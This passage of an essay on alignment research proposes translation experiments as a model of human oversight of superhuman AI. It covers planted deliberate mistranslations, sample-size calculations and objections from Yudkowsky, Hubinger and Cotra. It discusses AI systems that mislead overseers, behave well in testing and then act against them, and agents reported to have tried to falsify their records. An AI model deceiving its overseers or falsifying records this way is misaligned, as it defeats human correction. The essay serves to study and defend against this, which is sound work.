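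Among experiments with people, *Should I Share this Translation?* comes closest to Cotra's design. Its participants didn't train the translator, which omits half of that design but makes the experiment much cheaper. The study is a good starting point for four changes, each addressing one difference between translation and oversight.

### Keeping bilinguals out until the end

That experiment used bilinguals' labels to choose its sentences, but an overseer of superhuman AI has nobody to pick out the clear cases for her. In a test closer to superhuman oversight, the researchers would choose the texts, build the aids and settle on their analysis without knowing which translations were right. Bilinguals would then grade everything once.

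Checking a method against the correct answers during development lets expert knowledge shape it, even though it is supposed to work without experts. Burns and colleagues say they made such checks many times while improving their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

The next two changes require planted errors, and someone who reads both languages has to confirm that each one is an error. A separate team could do this, as long as it has no contact with the participants or the people building the aids.

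This change makes the researchers almost as ignorant as real overseers while they choose a method. Expert knowledge still shapes the translation system, though, and any aid trained on human quality ratings. The change also requires tasks that bilinguals still do better than the system, which may already rule out ordinary French prose.

Grading will probably cost more than paying the participants. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) estimates that paying one professional to go through 10,000 pairs of source and translation costs about $48,920, or $4.89 a pair. At that rate, having three professionals grade 40 documents of 20 sentences each would cost about $11,700. *Should I Share this Translation?* paid each participant $5, plus $2 for those who did well. The grading cost is fixed if participants only accept or reject translations, but if they edit the translations or train the translator, as Cotra proposed,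 every new version needs grading.

### Whole documents

Machine translation research has long relied on isolated sentences. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) argues for evaluating whole documents and notes that raters mostly saw single sentences in random order. An experiment closer to superhuman oversight needs errors that can't be detected from any single sentence.

Suppose a hospital leaflet mentions an old medicine and a new one, then tells the patient to stop taking "it" after a week. In the source, the pronoun's grammatical gender shows that "it" means the old medicine. In English, "it" seems to mean the new one. Anyone who checked that sentence alone against its source would approve the translation, but the patient would stop taking the wrong medicine.

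Whole documents can also make a reader's job easier, because context exposes some mistakes. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), four professional translators rated translations and marked errors with and without the source text, and the results were comparable. But they were professionals, and similar overall results don't guarantee that they would catch a particular dangerous error. The experiment should therefore include the same kinds of document with ordinary one-sentence errors, to separate the effect of longer texts from the effect of errors that spread.

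This change brings the task closer to checking a research project. But a translated leaflet is short, it still has a source text that determines what it should mean, and its later sentences don't build on earlier ones.

### A translator that misleads

If the translator is honest and knows far more than the participants, they do best by accepting everything it produces, so researchers can't distinguish good oversight from blind trust. In some documents, the researchers could therefore instruct a language model to mistranslate one chosen point, such as who has to pay for repairs, and translate the rest faithfully. Participants would know that this might happen, but not where. Other participants would see an honest translation of the same document, or one with an accidental error on the same point.

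The comparison between the deliberate and the accidental error matters most, because if an aid exposes only accidental errors, results from ordinary translation give little evidence of how well it would work against a system that misleads. The researchers could also tell the translator in some cases which aid the reader has, since a capable system may find out how its overseer checks its work. If participants can ask the translator questions, its answers can support the false version.

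The model's aim is still artificial, because the researchers chose it, they know exactly what it is, and it covers a single point. The model is following an instruction and may do so half-heartedly or clumsily, so catching it is only weak evidence that people could catch a system that acquired an aim in training and has reason to hide it. The texts should be invented and have no consequences for anyone, and the researchers should tell participants afterwards which translations were false.

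### Inbound texts

The participants in *Should I Share this Translation?* could read the original. The researchers left people who can read only the translation to future work, but they described what would have to change:

| Aid | For a sender who reads only the source | For a reader who reads only the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Mark words she can't read | Mark words she can read |
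| Written assessment | In the language of the source | In the language of the translation |
| Back-translation | Gives her a second text to compare with her own | No longer suitable, since it produces text she can't read |
| Question-and-answer table | Questions come from the original | Questions come from the back-translation, with answers from it and from the translation |

The switch could reverse the ranking of the aids, so such an experiment would be a much fairer test of whether comparison works better than a verdict.

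Inbound texts put participants in a position closer to that of overseers who don't know the answer, but people may still know much more about leases and hospital leaflets than anyone knows about the results of a new line of research. To reduce this advantage, experimenters should include true but surprising statements in some documents. Otherwise participants could do well by rejecting whatever seems unusual.

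### How many people it takes

Suppose the researchers want to know whether an aid raises the share of right decisions from 65% to 75%. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size if it exists (80% power), and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. If every judgement is independent, each group needs

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25))² / 0.10² ≈ 330 judgements

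The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.70 is the average of the two rates.

But 20 judgements from one person aren't independent, because some people are more careful or more suspicious than others. If each person makes *m* judgements and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95:

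| Judgements per person | Correlation within a person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | about 330 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.05 | about 640 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.20 | about 1,580 | 79 |
| 4 | 0.05 | about 380 | 95 |

As the last row shows, an experiment with whole documents needs three times as many people, because someone who can judge 20 sentences in a quarter of an hour may get through only four leaflets.

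*Should I Share this Translation?* had 18 people per aid, but its reported standard errors are about the size expected from 360 independent judgements. If the correlation between judgements by the same person were 0.05, the standard errors should be about 1.4 times as large. The question-and-answer table's lead of 11.8 points over error highlights would still be statistically significant, but its lead of 7.2 points over the written assessment, one of the main results in favour of comparison aids, would not.

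More participants can't make up for too few texts. If everybody judges the same 20 sentences, the result might depend on something peculiar to those sentences, so it is better to give each person a different selection from a larger pool.

It takes still more people to test whether a difference between translation and oversight matters. To find out whether an aid that helps senders also helps inbound readers, researchers have to compare its effect on each, which requires four groups. If the aid raises accuracy from 65% to 75% for senders and does nothing for inbound readers, they need about 270 people in total to detect the difference between the two effects at a correlation of 0.05, compared with 64 for the original question. Piloting the design with a weak AI model in place of the participants would take hours instead of weeks, but it would reveal little about human habits.

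### Errors have to be rare

Test sets usually contain far more bad translations than ordinary use does. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language models, scores texts that a model has translated into another language and back. Most of these score near the top in normal use, so when *M-GATE* compared its automatic scores with those of three linguists, it drew equal numbers of texts from each quarter of the scale. This is a sensible way to test whether the scores agree at every level of quality, but in an oversight experiment the number of errors affects how people behave.

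In *Should I Share this Translation?*, half the translations were unsafe. People without help were right 62% of the time, and someone who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time, so it was worth looking for problems. If only one translation in ten were unsafe, people checking the same way would be right 71% of the time without help and 83% with the question-and-answer table, while someone who approved everything would be right 90% of the time.

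A person who notices that errors are rare and wants to be right as often as possible should stop looking for them, and would then catch none. Real users might keep looking because a missed error could hurt someone, but they would also get tired and have fewer errors to keep them alert. A catch rate measured on a test set where half the translations are wrong therefore probably overestimates how often users would catch rare errors.

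The obvious remedy is to make errors rare in the experiment too, but that requires many more participants. Suppose an aid raises the share of errors people catch from 50% to 60%, and each person judges 20 texts. Detecting the improvement takes about 56 people per group if ten of the texts are bad, about 200 if two are, and about 390 if only one is. A team on a limited budget could compare several aids on a set where half the texts are bad, then test the best one at a realistic error rate.

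### What the system has already learned

Burns and colleagues list several differences between their experiments and the superhuman case, and two of them bear on translation. The first is that their models had already learned from human-made examples. A strong model trained on people's answers to similar science questions may need only a hint from its weak supervisor to answer well. Nobody will have written examples of superhuman work, so the knowledge needed for it may be harder to draw out of a model.

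Translation systems have the same advantage. Even if no bilingual takes part in the experiment until the final grading, the system has already learned what a good translation looks like from huge amounts of text translated by thousands of bilinguals. An aid that asks the system to explain or correct its own translation may work well for that reason alone.

One way around this is to pick a language with little translated text. Researchers have tested language models by giving them a grammar book and other reference material for Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. But so few speakers could hardly grade a large experiment. The inventors of an artificial language could grade the translations because they know its rules, but it would be hard to get realistic leases and leaflets in that language.

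This difference may not be fatal. Burns and colleagues also used an old image classifier to supervise stronger models that had originally learned from pictures without labels, and these models did much better than their supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also worry that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. A model trained on human approval might then learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes even when it could give the correct answer. They think this was less of a problem in their experiments, because their strong models hadn't learned to imitate small ones. An experiment with human readers is closer to overseeing superhuman AI in this respect, because a general-purpose language model's training data includes a lot of text about what people find plausible. But testing for this problem would require training the translator on the participants' decisions,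 as in Cotra's original design.

Burns and colleagues add that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, so they plan to keep revising the set-up. They also suggest checking whether the differences matter, for instance by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models.

### Objections to practising on checkable tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky was cautiously optimistic about it compared with most other work outside MIRI, but he doubted that success on tasks experts can check would carry over to much more capable systems.

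He listed conditions that might hold in the experiment and fail later. The system may not yet be able to model human psychology in detail, training may not yet search very hard for answers that people approve of, and the system may not yet be changing the world it operates in. He thinks researchers who report a success should list such conditions openly. The translation experiment depends on all three. Instructing the translator to mislead relaxes only the first, and only slightly.

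Yudkowsky also thought the deeper problem was that nobody could tell what a model was thinking. Rewarding and correcting its output from outside doesn't solve that problem. Still, he saw some value in trying to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, and having people who are harder to fool check the result. Monolinguals fit the first role well, and bilinguals the second. He added the condition that researchers mustn't try too many times or use too capable a system. The limit on attempts is another reason to let the bilinguals grade only once.

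Hubinger's main objection was that a team trying to make a model useful at a particular task will spend much of its time on engineering unrelated to alignment. He wanted people to work directly on getting models to say truthfully what they know. A translation project could easily go wrong in this way and end up with a better app for tenants. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem. She feared that a call for honest models would lead people to correct falsehoods anyone could spot, when the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger found that point persuasive but still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

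Cotra found deception the hardest objection to answer. A superhuman system might behave well during testing and act against its overseers afterwards, and practice with honest but unreliable models might not prepare anyone for that. She conceded that she was very unsure how much the work would apply to such systems, and that her projects weren't designed to expose deceptive systems. But she thought it likely that milder deception would appear first, in systems that weren't yet good enough at it, and that researchers with practical experience would be better able to find and study it.

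The agents that tried out ways to falsify their records in July 2026 look like the kind of early case she had in mind. These attempts don't settle the argument, since investigators can count only the ones they find. Her reply assumes a period in which systems try to deceive people and often fail. An experiment with a misleading translator can imitate that period, because bilinguals can catch what the participants miss, but it can't show how long such a period would last.
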